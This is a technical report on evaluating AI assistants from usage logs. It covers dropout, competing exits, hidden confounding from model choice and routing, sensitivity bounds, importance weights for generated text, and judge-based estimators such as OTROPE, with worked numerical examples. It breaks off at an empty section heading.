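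The main analysis kept everyone by assuming that the people who left hadn't changed their minds. In the Trump experiment, this gave a difference of 7.0 points between the two chats. The effect would be smaller if the debunking chat strengthened the beliefs of some people who left it, as an argument might. But to cancel the effect, the 24 people who left that chat would have needed to become 68 points more certain on average. Believers' ratings already averaged about 65 across the study's questions, so they could hardly have risen that much.

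The results in *Just the Facts* are even more robust to dropout. Among people who finished, belief was 13.3 points lower after the debunking chat than after the unrelated one. If everyone who left the debunking chat had become completely certain, and everyone who left the unrelated chat had stopped believing altogether, the difference would still be 9.7 points.

Smaller effects were less robust. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories (95% interval 0.1 to 6.6 points lower). But 85.7% of that group returned for the survey, compared with 81.6% of the others. Weighting each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of returning, based partly on their belief right after the chat, reduced the difference to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The Lee bounds on the difference were 1.1 and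 5.7 points, but the range also included zero once Costello and colleagues accounted for sampling error.

### When leaving makes the outcome undefined

The people who left the debunking chat still had beliefs that someone could have measured. But if a user leaves after the second reply, their satisfaction with the tenth doesn't exist. Statisticians call this truncation by death, because a patient who has died has no memory or mobility to measure.

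Chu, Yang and Lu (2023) brought this problem into off-policy evaluation. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, developed an estimator for sequences of decisions. The estimator scores a policy by its outcomes among people who would always survive. Huang and Jiang (2026) say in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* that both methods need extra assumptions to produce a single number.

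Huang and Jiang calculate bounds instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $p_1$ be the share of users who stay under the reply that keeps more of them, $p_0$ the share who stay under the other reply, and $\mu_1$ the success rate among those who stay under the first. The first reply's success rate among people who would always stay is between

$$\frac{p_1\mu_1 - p_1 + p_0}{p_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_1\mu_1}{p_0},$$

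with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In the clarifying-question example, $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_0 = 0.81$ and $\mu_1 = 0.6$, which gives 55.6% and 66.7% again. Huang and Jiang calculate the bounds separately for each context and average them according to the target policy's choices, so the method can score a policy that asks questions only in some contexts. It also works with a log instead of an experiment if there is no unmeasured confounding of replies.

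They warn that a policy can do well among people who would survive whichever treatment they got, while causing deaths among others. So they also estimate survival under the policy among people whose survival depends on the treatment. An assistant's developer could similarly take the users who would stay after only one of the replies and report how many of them stay under the policy.

### Asking the people who left

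If the outcome still exists for the people who left, the most direct remedy is to contact a random sample of them. In World B, 50 of the 200 users disappeared. Suppose the company picks 20 of them at random, all 20 answer, and 4 say they solved their problem. That suggests 10 of the 50 did, so the overall success rate is (90 + 10)/200 = 50%. The standard error from asking only 20 people is small, about 1.7 points, because the people who left are only a quarter of all users. The company needs neither a shadow variable nor monotonicity, since it chose at random whom to ask.

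It does need answers, however. If only 10 of the 20 reply and we assume nothing about the others, the possible success rates span 12.5 points, which is half the original range of 25 but still wide. People who have already left once may be especially hard to reach. Two months after the Trump experiment, Costello and colleagues opened another survey to its participants. Of the 435 believers who had finished the experiment, 270 took part, but none of the 27 who had quit did. A company may get more replies by asking one short question through a different channel and paying generously, which it can more easily afford for 20 people than for every user who leaves.

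## Users who choose their own model and the confounding this causes

The debunking experiments assigned each person a chat at random, so the groups were alike at the start. Users of a commercial assistant often choose which language model answers them, and Jin and Syrgkanis study how this distorts a usage log. A reader who likes concise summaries may pick a model known for writing them and also rate it more favorably. A difficult code base may affect both which assistant a programmer uses and whether its fix works.

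Their causal graph has five variables: the recorded context ($X$), the user's unrecorded state ($U$), the chosen model ($A$), its reply ($M$) and the outcome ($Y$), a score from 0 to 1. The user's state affects the choice of model and the outcome. The context and the model determine the reply, apart from the model's own randomness. In the graph, the user's state has no direct effect on the reply, and the model affects the outcome only through the reply.

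Suppose half of an assistant's users are beginners and half are experts, and the log doesn't record which. The percentages are the shares of users satisfied by each kind of reply.

| | Beginners | Experts | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Long reply | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Suppose short replies satisfy 60% of users and long replies satisfy 75%. A quick model writes short replies 80% of the time and a thorough model 20% of the time. If everyone used the quick model, 63% would be satisfied (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 75%), compared with 72% if everyone used the thorough model. But if 80% of beginners choose the quick model and 80% of experts choose the thorough one, the satisfaction rates in the log are 74.4% for the quick model and 62.4% for the thorough one. The thorough model looks worse because more of its users are experts, who are harder to please.

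### An experiment and a simulator

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data: the large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns each model on stored contexts. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when a user in context $x$ got reply $m$. Their theorem gives the value of model $a$ in that context as

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}\left[r^*(x,M)\right].$$

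In the experiment, the model is unrelated to the user's state. Since that state doesn't affect the reply directly either, short and long replies both go to an even mix of beginners and experts. Short replies score 60% and long replies score 75%. The simulator gives the frequency with which each model writes a short reply. Weighting the two scores by how often each model writes short and long replies gives the correct 63% and 72%, and averaging over contexts gives each model's overall value.

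The simulator can't replace the experiment. In the log, 34 of every 50 short replies went to beginners, so short replies score 67.2% and long ones 69.6%. With those scores, the simulator gives the models 67.7% and 69.1%, and most of the 9-point difference disappears.

The theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and the average outcome of users randomly assigned to a model already identifies that model's value. The simulator is therefore not needed to identify the value, although Jin and Syrgkanis describe both the experiment and the simulator as necessary. The simulator makes the estimate more precise, because a rating of a short reply helps to evaluate both models. The log can reduce the error further, for example by showing which features of a reply tend to predict satisfaction.

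### Five assumptions

The theorem first assumes that the experiment randomizes the model. Users can undo this by switching models. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let paying users pick a model and turn automatic switching on or off. If someone assigned to the quick model switches, the company should still count the result under the quick model. It then measures the effect of being assigned that model, which may differ from the effect of using it.

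Second, the simulator must reproduce the replies that users would have received, and the experiment must include replies like them. A company can reproduce the replies if it stores every input to the model and can still run the same version.

Third, the same reply to the same user in the same context must have the same chance of success in the log, in the experiment and after deployment. This can fail if people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. The graph's assumption that the model matters only through its reply is also questionable, because models differ in speed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company's coding assistant sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. The text of a reply doesn't show how long the user waited, but the analyst could record the wait as part of the reply.

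The fourth assumption is that the reply is unrelated to the user's hidden state, given the context and the model. Jin and Syrgkanis say this restricts their method to a single round with a model that keeps no state between uses. In a longer conversation, a beginner and an expert may open with identical messages but write different follow-ups, so the later replies depend on which of them is typing. An analyst can treat each turn separately, with the conversation so far as context, but the result describes one new reply inserted into an old conversation. Evaluating a model over a whole conversation would require the simulator to imitate the users as well.

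Memory causes the same problem in the first turn. If the assistant remembers that a user is a doctor, it may reply differently to the same question. The assumption holds only if the context includes the remembered facts.

The experiment's contexts must also match those of the population the company cares about. Results from free accounts may not apply to paying customers, who ask different questions. Reweighting can correct for recorded differences, but only under further assumptions.

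Even if all five hold, users who leave before giving an outcome can bias the experiment, as they could in the debunking study.

### When the log helped

To test the methods on real summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis had 20 systems summarize 48 news articles and a language model grade the results. They invented four types of reader who weighted the grades differently. They built logs in which the reader's type influenced the choice of system, and experiments in which it didn't. They then used each method to recommend a system for held-out articles. A method's regret is how far, on average, its recommended summary scored below the best available one.

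| Log entries | Randomized ratings | Experiment alone | Log alone | Log and experiment pooled | Log used only to find useful features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0330 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 0.0365 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0184 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 0.0124 |

With 20 randomized ratings, pooling them with the log reduced regret by 14% to 25%. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than pooling. These differences are uncertain. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 with the larger log. That change is about as big as the benefit of pooling and is presumably due to chance, since each run tested the methods on only about ten articles.

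When Jin and Syrgkanis switched to a stricter score that rewarded only near-excellent summaries, using the log raised average regret from 0.0376 for the experiment alone to 0.0423 for the pooled method. In a separate test where a known formula generated the outcomes, they tested six levels of confounding. With 20,000 log entries and 20 randomized ratings, pooling did better than the experiment alone at every level, but with 100 ratings the experiment alone did better at every level except zero confounding.

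Off-policy evaluation requires estimating each model's average value, and the methods ranked differently on that task. With 20,000 log entries and 100 to 800 randomized ratings, the typical error was 0.084 for the experiment alone, 0.048 for the log alone and 0.020 for the method that used the log only to find useful features. This last method was the worst at recommending a system for each article.

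The coding test used real software bugs and fixes proposed by AI agents. The feature-finding method relied on statistics such as the size of a fix. When the score ignored whether the fix worked, this method had 0.0039 less regret than the better of two methods that used the log's outcomes directly. When the score gave full weight to working fixes, it had 0.0415 more. The statistics explained 35% of the variation in the first score and 8% in the second. A company could make the same mistake if it learns from its log which replies are neat and well organized when it wants to know which ones solve problems.

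Jin and Syrgkanis chose how strongly hidden traits influenced these logs, but a company doesn't know how strong that influence is in its own log. They recommend confirming deployment decisions with a live randomized test.

### Hidden causes in an assistant's log

Software also chooses models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that picked between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Because the reasoning model gets harder questions, a raw comparison of the two models would make it look worse than it is.

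OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The same message could therefore go to different models in different weeks, so the log should record the router's version. One user's switch could also change which model later users get, in which case the records aren't fully independent. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled their messages, so heavy users were more likely to get those versions.

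A user may get a reply from a model other than the one they selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model regardless of the user's selection. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that this routing happens message by message and that the switch is temporary. A log with one model name per conversation would therefore list the wrong model for some replies.

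The way models are chosen has also changed over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on a $5 plan, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. With GPT-6, users can choose how much ChatGPT thinks, and their options depend on their plan. A log that covers all these periods mixes router decisions, defaults and user choices.

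Memory can affect replies in ways that a single conversation doesn't show. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about safety concerns in a user's earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. A log without the note would show an unusually cautious reply to an ordinary-looking question. If people in distress also leave sooner, the analyst might wrongly conclude that cautious replies make users leave.

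Software updates can be just as hard to see. In 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant to three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. From April 16 to April 20, a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) limited the length of replies, which lowered scores by 3% on one internal test. The bug affected people who took long breaks, who may differ from other users.

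Some faults are less closely tied to particular users. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. If such an error affects both replies being compared equally often and at random, it makes a difference between them harder to detect but doesn't confound the comparison.

Recording the full input and settings would solve many of these problems, but not all.

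| Cause | Would a complete technical record be enough? |
|---|---|
| Memory and notes from earlier chats | Yes, if the company saves the text the model received |
| System prompts, updates and bugs | Yes, if the company saves the exact version behind each reply |
| Routers | Yes, if the company saves the router's inputs, its version and the probability of each model |
| Usage limits | Yes, if the company saves how much each user had left |
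| The user's choice of model or effort | No, because the record doesn't include the reason for the choice |

A complete record removes the confounding, but positivity still fails for requests that a router always sends to the same model.

Anthropic's change to the default effort is an example of the last row. Most users kept the new medium setting. Those who raised it probably had harder tasks or cared more about quality, so comparing the two settings would also mean comparing two kinds of users. The log records which setting each person used but not their reason for using it.

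### Frustrated users who switch and then leave

A hidden trait can affect both the choice of model and the exit. Suppose 1,000 users can stay with a default model or switch to a stronger one, and 400 of them are frustrated, which the log doesn't record. Frustrated users are more likely to switch, more likely to give up with either model, and harder to help. The outcome is "solved by this assistant today", and giving up is a competing exit.

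| | Users | Gave up | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model, calm | 500 | 50 | 300 |
| Default model, frustrated | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| **Default model, all** | **600** | **100 (16.7%)** | **320 (53.3%)** |
| Strong model, calm | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Strong model, frustrated | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| **Strong model, all** | **400** | **160 (40.0%)** | **160 (40.0%)** |

Within each group, the strong model solves 10 percentage points more of the problems than the default model and has no effect on how many users give up. When the groups are pooled, it seems to solve 13 points fewer and to drive away more than twice as many users. If all 1,000 users had the same model, the default would solve 44% of their problems and the strong model 54%, and 26% of users would give up with either one.

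Propensity weights don't help if the propensity model leaves out frustration. Every user of the strong model then gets the same weight, 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the estimate is still 40%.

The estimate of the direct effect is wrong too. Among users who didn't give up, the default model solved 64.0% of problems (320 of 500) and the strong model 66.7% (160 of 240). If nobody could give up, the figures would be 56.0% and 70.7%, assuming the frustrated users who stayed were typical of those who left.

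As in the estrogen trial, random assignment would correct the cumulative incidence but not the direct effect. The same calculation would then give 59.5% and 73.0%.

The default model may frustrate a user with a bad first answer. If the user then switches to the strong model and leaves, assigning each user to the last model used counts the departure against the strong model, even though the default model caused it.

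### From an assumed strength to a range

When a company can't measure a hidden trait, it can ask how much the trait could change the results. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, start with an assumed limit, $\Gamma$, on how strongly hidden causes affect the choice. Let $e(a,x)$ be the propensity given the recorded context and $e(a,x,u)$ the propensity if the hidden trait were known as well. The assumption is that

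$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)} \cdot \frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)} \le \Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no unmeasured confounding. If $\Gamma = 2$, knowing the hidden trait could at most double or halve the odds that a user gets a particular reply. This is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006.

For a yes-or-no outcome, let $p$ be the success rate among users who got the reply. We need to know how often it would have succeeded among the users who didn't get it. Under the assumption, neither successes nor failures can be more than $\Gamma$ times as common, or as rare, among those users. Their success rate must therefore be between

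$$\max\left\{\frac{p}{\Gamma},\; 1-\Gamma(1-p)\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left\{\Gamma p,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Gamma}\right\}.$$

In the example, 40% of users had the strong model, and it solved 40% of their problems. With $\Gamma = 2$, it would have solved between 20% and 70% of the other users' problems. Its overall value is then between 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28% and 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58%.

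| Assumed Γ | Default model, solved | Strong model, solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.5 | 46.2% to 59.6% | 32.0% to 52.0% |
| 2 | 42.7% to 62.7% | 28.0% to 58.0% |
| 4.5 | 36.7% to 67.9% | 21.3% to 68.0% |
| True value | 44% | 54% |

The two ranges begin to overlap when $\Gamma$ is about 1.33, so a fairly weak hidden cause could explain the default model's apparent lead.

To get bounds for a policy, Hess and colleagues average the bounds for each reply, weighted by how often the policy would choose it in each context. With $\Gamma = 2$, a policy that gave each model to a random half of users would solve between 35% and 60% of problems. Their method allows any fixed number of possible replies. They also prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range is valid under the same assumption.

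Choosing $\Gamma$ is difficult. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest leaving out each recorded trait in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. The analyst then assumes that the hidden trait matters about as much as a recorded one. This assumption could make $\Gamma$ much too small if the log records account type and language but not mood.

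They also use randomized data. For a job-training program that had randomly decided who was eligible, they raised the limit $\Gamma$ until the lower bound it gave no longer exceeded the one implied by the randomization. A company with a small experiment could do something similar. If the experiment found solution rates of 44% and 54%, $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 1.78 for both ranges to include those rates. This is only a minimum, and the true limit in the example is 4.5, because the odds of having the strong model are 3 to 1 for frustrated users and 2 to 3 for all users together.

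### What the bounds would need to cover exits

If no records are lost and each user chooses a model only once, competing exits need no new method. A user who gives up counts as unsolved, so the bounds above already apply to the cumulative incidence of solutions. The company should repeat the calculation for giving up. With $\Gamma = 2$, the ranges are 13% to 23% for the default model and 28% to 58% for the strong one. Both exclude the true value of 26%, and together they wrongly suggest that the strong model makes more users give up. The ranges for solutions did include the true values at the same $\Gamma$. The chosen $\Gamma$ therefore has to be plausible for exits as well as solutions, and here it would need to be at least 2.4 for the exit ranges to include the true value.

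When records are lost, the calculation needs a second limit, on how strongly the hidden trait affects whether a record lasts. Suppose the strong model's 40% success rate came from only 80% of its users because the records of the other 20% had stopped. If the second limit is also 2, the success rate among all its users is between 36% and 46%. Using that range in the first calculation widens the model's overall range from 28%–58% to 25%–62%.

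*Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (2025) takes a related approach in HIV prevention trials, treating continued observation as a form of selection and applying existing bounds for selection bias. In a second analysis, it changes the infection rate assumed for people after they drop out and recalculates the treatment's effect. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) and *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) provide sensitivity analyses for hidden confounding with event times.

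To bound the direct effect, the analyst would also need a limit on how strongly the hidden trait affects giving up. If the company can't tell whether a silent user solved the problem or gave up, the type of exit is also uncertain. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (2025) addresses this problem for causes of failure that are missing for reasons related to the cause itself.

Repeated choices are harder to handle because a hidden trait that can distort the weight by a factor of up to 1.5 at each turn can distort the accumulated weight by a factor of up to 58 after ten turns. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) extends the marginal sensitivity model to treatments that change over time, for policies that raise or lower the odds of treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds for sequences of decisions that assume a memoryless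 hidden cause, meaning one that doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Frustration usually does carry over, since a user annoyed by the third reply is likely to still be annoyed at the fourth.

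## Judging a new language model from an older model's logs

The bounds on hidden confounding still assume that some users in the log got each model. A company deciding whether to release a new language model usually has logs from the old one only, and most of the new model's replies will be texts that no user has seen. This violates positivity, and even a perfect record of the context doesn't fix that.

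### One weight for 200 tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, so the importance weight of a reply with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is a product too:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

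If a reply has 200 tokens and the new model gives each of them a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* avoids such products by reducing each reply to a tool and a style, but that doesn't help a company whose new model differs mainly in what it writes.

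Uneven weights shrink the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. In the support log, 80 easy conversations had a weight of 6.25 and 270 hard ones had a weight of 1.85. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 4,050, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/4,050, or about 247, which is roughly 100 fewer than the 350 conversations that were weighted.

The problem is far worse for text. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ replies of $T$ tokens have an effective sample size of about $n\,e^{-Ts^2}$, since correct weights average 1. For 10,000 replies of 200 tokens, that is about 1,350 if $s$ is 0.1 and about 3 if $s$ is 0.2.

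*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in tests on four kinds of agent task. One doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰, although the score it was estimating can't exceed 1.

### When the effective sample size looks healthy

The formula for the effective sample size is a rule of thumb from the early 1990s. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that the formula ignores the outcome, and finds it highly unreliable for ordinary importance weighting when a few weights can be extremely large. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation makes so many approximations that the result is hard to consider even a reasonable estimate.

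A worse problem with text is that weighted estimates can rank policies no better than chance, even after the weights are stabilized. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, and used GPT-5's grades as the truth. The raw weights had an effective sample size below 1% of the log. Stabilizing the weights raised this to above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, when guessing would get about 50%.

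The effective sample size depends only on how evenly the weight is spread across the logged replies, so it doesn't account for replies missing from the log. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measure what share of the logged replies would be typical of the new model. A reply counts as typical if its average surprise per token (the negative log probability under the new model) is no higher than the 90th percentile for the new model's own replies. They advise against relying on the log if this share is under 70%. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, the share was 19% to 49%.

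They also derive a lower limit on the standard error. If typical replies make up a share $\alpha$ of the new model's replies and a share $\beta$ of the log, then

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the minimum noise in the outcome and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models distribute their replies within the typical region. With $\alpha = 0.9$, shares of 19% to 49% make $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ only 1.3 to 2.1. But the total penalty they report is 24-fold to 61-fold, so most of it apparently comes from $\chi^2$. A log that passes the 70% test could still be nearly useless.

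The probabilities may also be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan included a copy of the logging model, whose importance weights should all have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the log. They attribute this to unreliable probabilities from feeding the stored replies back into the model.

### Replies the old model could never give

Some replies have a propensity of exactly zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show what inverse propensity scoring does with them. Let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be the set of replies that the logging policy could never give in context $x$. Then

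$$\text{Bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{a\in\,\mathcal{U}(x)} \pi_e(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a).$$

The method in effect gives every missing reply an outcome of 0. In this report's first example, asking a clarifying question would solve 85% of simple problems and 40% of tangled ones, or 62.5% overall. If the old assistant had never asked about tangled problems, the estimate would be 85 × 5/1,000 = 42.5%, which is 0.5 × 40% = 20 points too low. The 100 remaining conversations would all have a weight of 5, so their effective sample size would be 100, the maximum possible.

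Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give 85%, which is correct only for simple problems. The weights sum to only 500 when they should sum to about 1,000, which is a useful warning. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%.

At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always get the same reply. That reply has a propensity of 1, and the log has no data on how users would have reacted to any other reply to that input. The model's internal probabilities can still be below 1. If they are 60% for a question and 40% for a direct answer, the assistant always asks the question, and an analyst who uses 60% as the propensity gives each question a weight 1.67 times too large.

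Many systems sample each token at random from a shortlist of the most probable tokens. If the old model works this way, it can't produce a reply that contains even one token outside its shortlist. If each token in the new model's replies has a 0.5% chance of falling outside the old model's shortlist, independently of the others, then 63% of its 200-token replies could never have appeared in the log.

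If the old model refused every request of a certain kind, the log records what users did after a refusal but not whether an answer would have helped or harmed them. Counting the missing outcomes as 0 makes a more permissive model look worse than it is when the outcome is a solution, and safer than it is when the outcome is harm. Suppose the old model refused 5% of requests, the new one would answer all of those, and a tenth of those answers would cause harm. The estimate would then miss harm in 0.5% of conversations.

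If the analyst treats the choice of model as the action, a model that the company has never deployed has a propensity of zero, so its weights are undefined. Treating the text as the action makes the weights defined in principle, because an older model that samples from its whole vocabulary could have written almost any reply. However, these weights are the unstable products described above.

Sachdeva and colleagues also show that the bias can lead a company to choose the wrong policy. Suppose outcomes range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's replies could never appear in the log, the method may choose that policy however large the log is, because it counts the missing replies as 0, the best possible outcome. They suggest excluding such replies, predicting their outcomes with a model, or considering only policies that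 rarely give them. They find the last option particularly effective, but it doesn't suit a company that needs to evaluate one specific model.

### What capping hides

Capping can't help with a reply that never appears in the log, because there is no weight to cap. If the reply is rare, a cap can make the diagnostics look better while biasing the estimate, as in the health-coaching example. Suppose the old model wrote a certain kind of reply once in 10,000 times, and the new model writes it a fifth of the time. In a log of 10,000 replies with one of this kind, that reply gets a weight of 2,000 and the others get 0.8 each.

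| | No cap | Weights capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 25 | about 7,300 |
| Share of the weighted log that is of the rare kind | 20% | 0.6% |

There is also a 37% chance that the log contains no such reply. All the weights would then be equal, and the effective sample size would be the full 10,000.

### Users who left and logs nobody kept

Exits can also create gaps in the log. Suppose the old assistant opened with a long list of questions, and every impatient user left by the third turn. A new assistant with a short opening would keep some of these users, but the log has no data on what happens to them in later turns.

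If the old assistant occasionally used a short opening, the users who got it can represent the rest. Suppose it did so for 50 of 1,000 impatient users and all 50 stayed. If the new assistant's next reply is one that the old assistant gave a fifth of the time, only about 10 users have logs that match both replies, and each gets a weight of 1/0.05 × 1/0.2 = 100. If the old assistant never used a short opening, no users have matching logs.

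If a user leaves after a reply that the new assistant would also give, that correctly counts as a competing exit, not a gap in this sense.

Some conversations never enter the log, for example when a business customer's contract forbids storing them. Their chance $v$ of staying in view is zero, so the weight $1/v$ is undefined. If this applies to 30% of users and the estimate for the others is 50.6%, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 35.4% to 65.4%. The company should report 50.6% as the rate for the users whose logs it keeps. Giving other customers more weight to make up for the missing ones would mean assuming that the two groups are alike.

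### Grouping replies by meaning

Two models may often give the same advice even if they rarely write the same sentence. Suppose the old model recommends restarting the router in 20% of its replies to a question and the new one does so in 40%. Weighting by advice gives each logged reply that recommends a restart a weight of 2, whatever its wording.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, build weights of this kind. They represent each sentence as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The weight compares how often each policy writes something near the logged sentence $s$:

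$$w(s,x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid x)}\left[K(s,s')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[K(s,s')\right]},$$

where $K$ is large for similar sentences and small for different ones. Positivity then requires only that the old system sometimes wrote something similar to whatever the new one would write. To keep the bias small, similar sentences should also have similar outcomes. "Delete the file" and "don't delete the file" may lie close together. Wider groups give steadier weights but mix more replies that work differently.

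Kiyohara and colleagues use these weights to learn which prompt to give a fixed language model. In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, their method learned a better policy from 500 records than rival methods did from 8,000. In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B wrote movie descriptions, and a second model trained on MovieLens ratings simulated users' reactions. With 50,000 records, their method's policy had an improvement over using no prompt about five times as large as the rival methods' on average.

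Those are good results for choosing prompts, but they don't show how accurately the weights estimate a policy's value. The analyst also needs to estimate how often the old system would write something similar, either by running it repeatedly or by fitting another model.

### New replies to old prompts

A company can also run the new model on stored prompts and have an automated judge grade the replies. This needs no importance weights, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend it for open-ended text. They calibrate a cheap judge against a small set of more expensive grades. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, their method ranked 94% of pairs of policies correctly on average. With expensive grades for only 5% of the replies, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost.

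Instead of positivity, the method assumes that the calibrated judge is also right on average about the new model's replies. This assumption failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose replies the judge overrated by 0.31, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan caught the error by comparing the judge's scores with the expensive grades on a small sample of that model's replies, a step they recommend for high-stakes decisions.

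Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, correct the judge without new human grades. They start with $n$ old replies $z_i$ that people have graded and $N$ ungraded replies $\tilde z_j$ from the new model. The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\right],$$

where $\hat g$ is the judge's grade and $g^*$ is the human one. The second sum is a weighted average of the judge's errors on old replies. To choose the weights, Xiang and colleagues use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another. Here it gives more weight to old replies that lie near the new ones in a space of meanings. No token probabilities enter the calculation, so it works for models that a company can reach only through an API.

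The old replies must cover every region of this space where the new model's replies fall, and the judge's error must change only gradually across it. The estimate also works without good weights if the judge is accurate.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preferences between pairs of replies, estimating how often people preferred the new model's reply to an opponent's. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the graded replies came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they came from three open-weight models. Five small language models together served as the judge. The table gives the average error over 10 runs, in percentage points.

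| New model | True win rate | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Equal weights on the judge's errors | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.7% | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |

An error of 1 point from the logs of a much weaker model is impressive, but it depends on the settings. When Xiang and colleagues cut the number of dimensions in the space of meanings from 128 to 64, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, barely better than the 8.0 points from equal weights. A company that doesn't know the true win rate can't tell which setting is better.

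An analyst can at least check whether the old logs cover the kinds of replies the new model gives. Xiang and colleagues divided the distance from each new reply to the nearest old reply by its distance to the nearest other new reply. The ratio averaged 0.98 for GPT-4, which suggests good coverage. It averaged 5.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the overlap assumption is doubtful for that model, which also had the largest errors.

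More data may not help much either. Part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of graded replies and $d_0$ is the effective dimension of the old replies, which Xiang and colleagues estimate at 24 to 29. If $d_0=24$, halving that part takes $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many graded replies, though actual errors may shrink faster.

### Simulating the rest of the task

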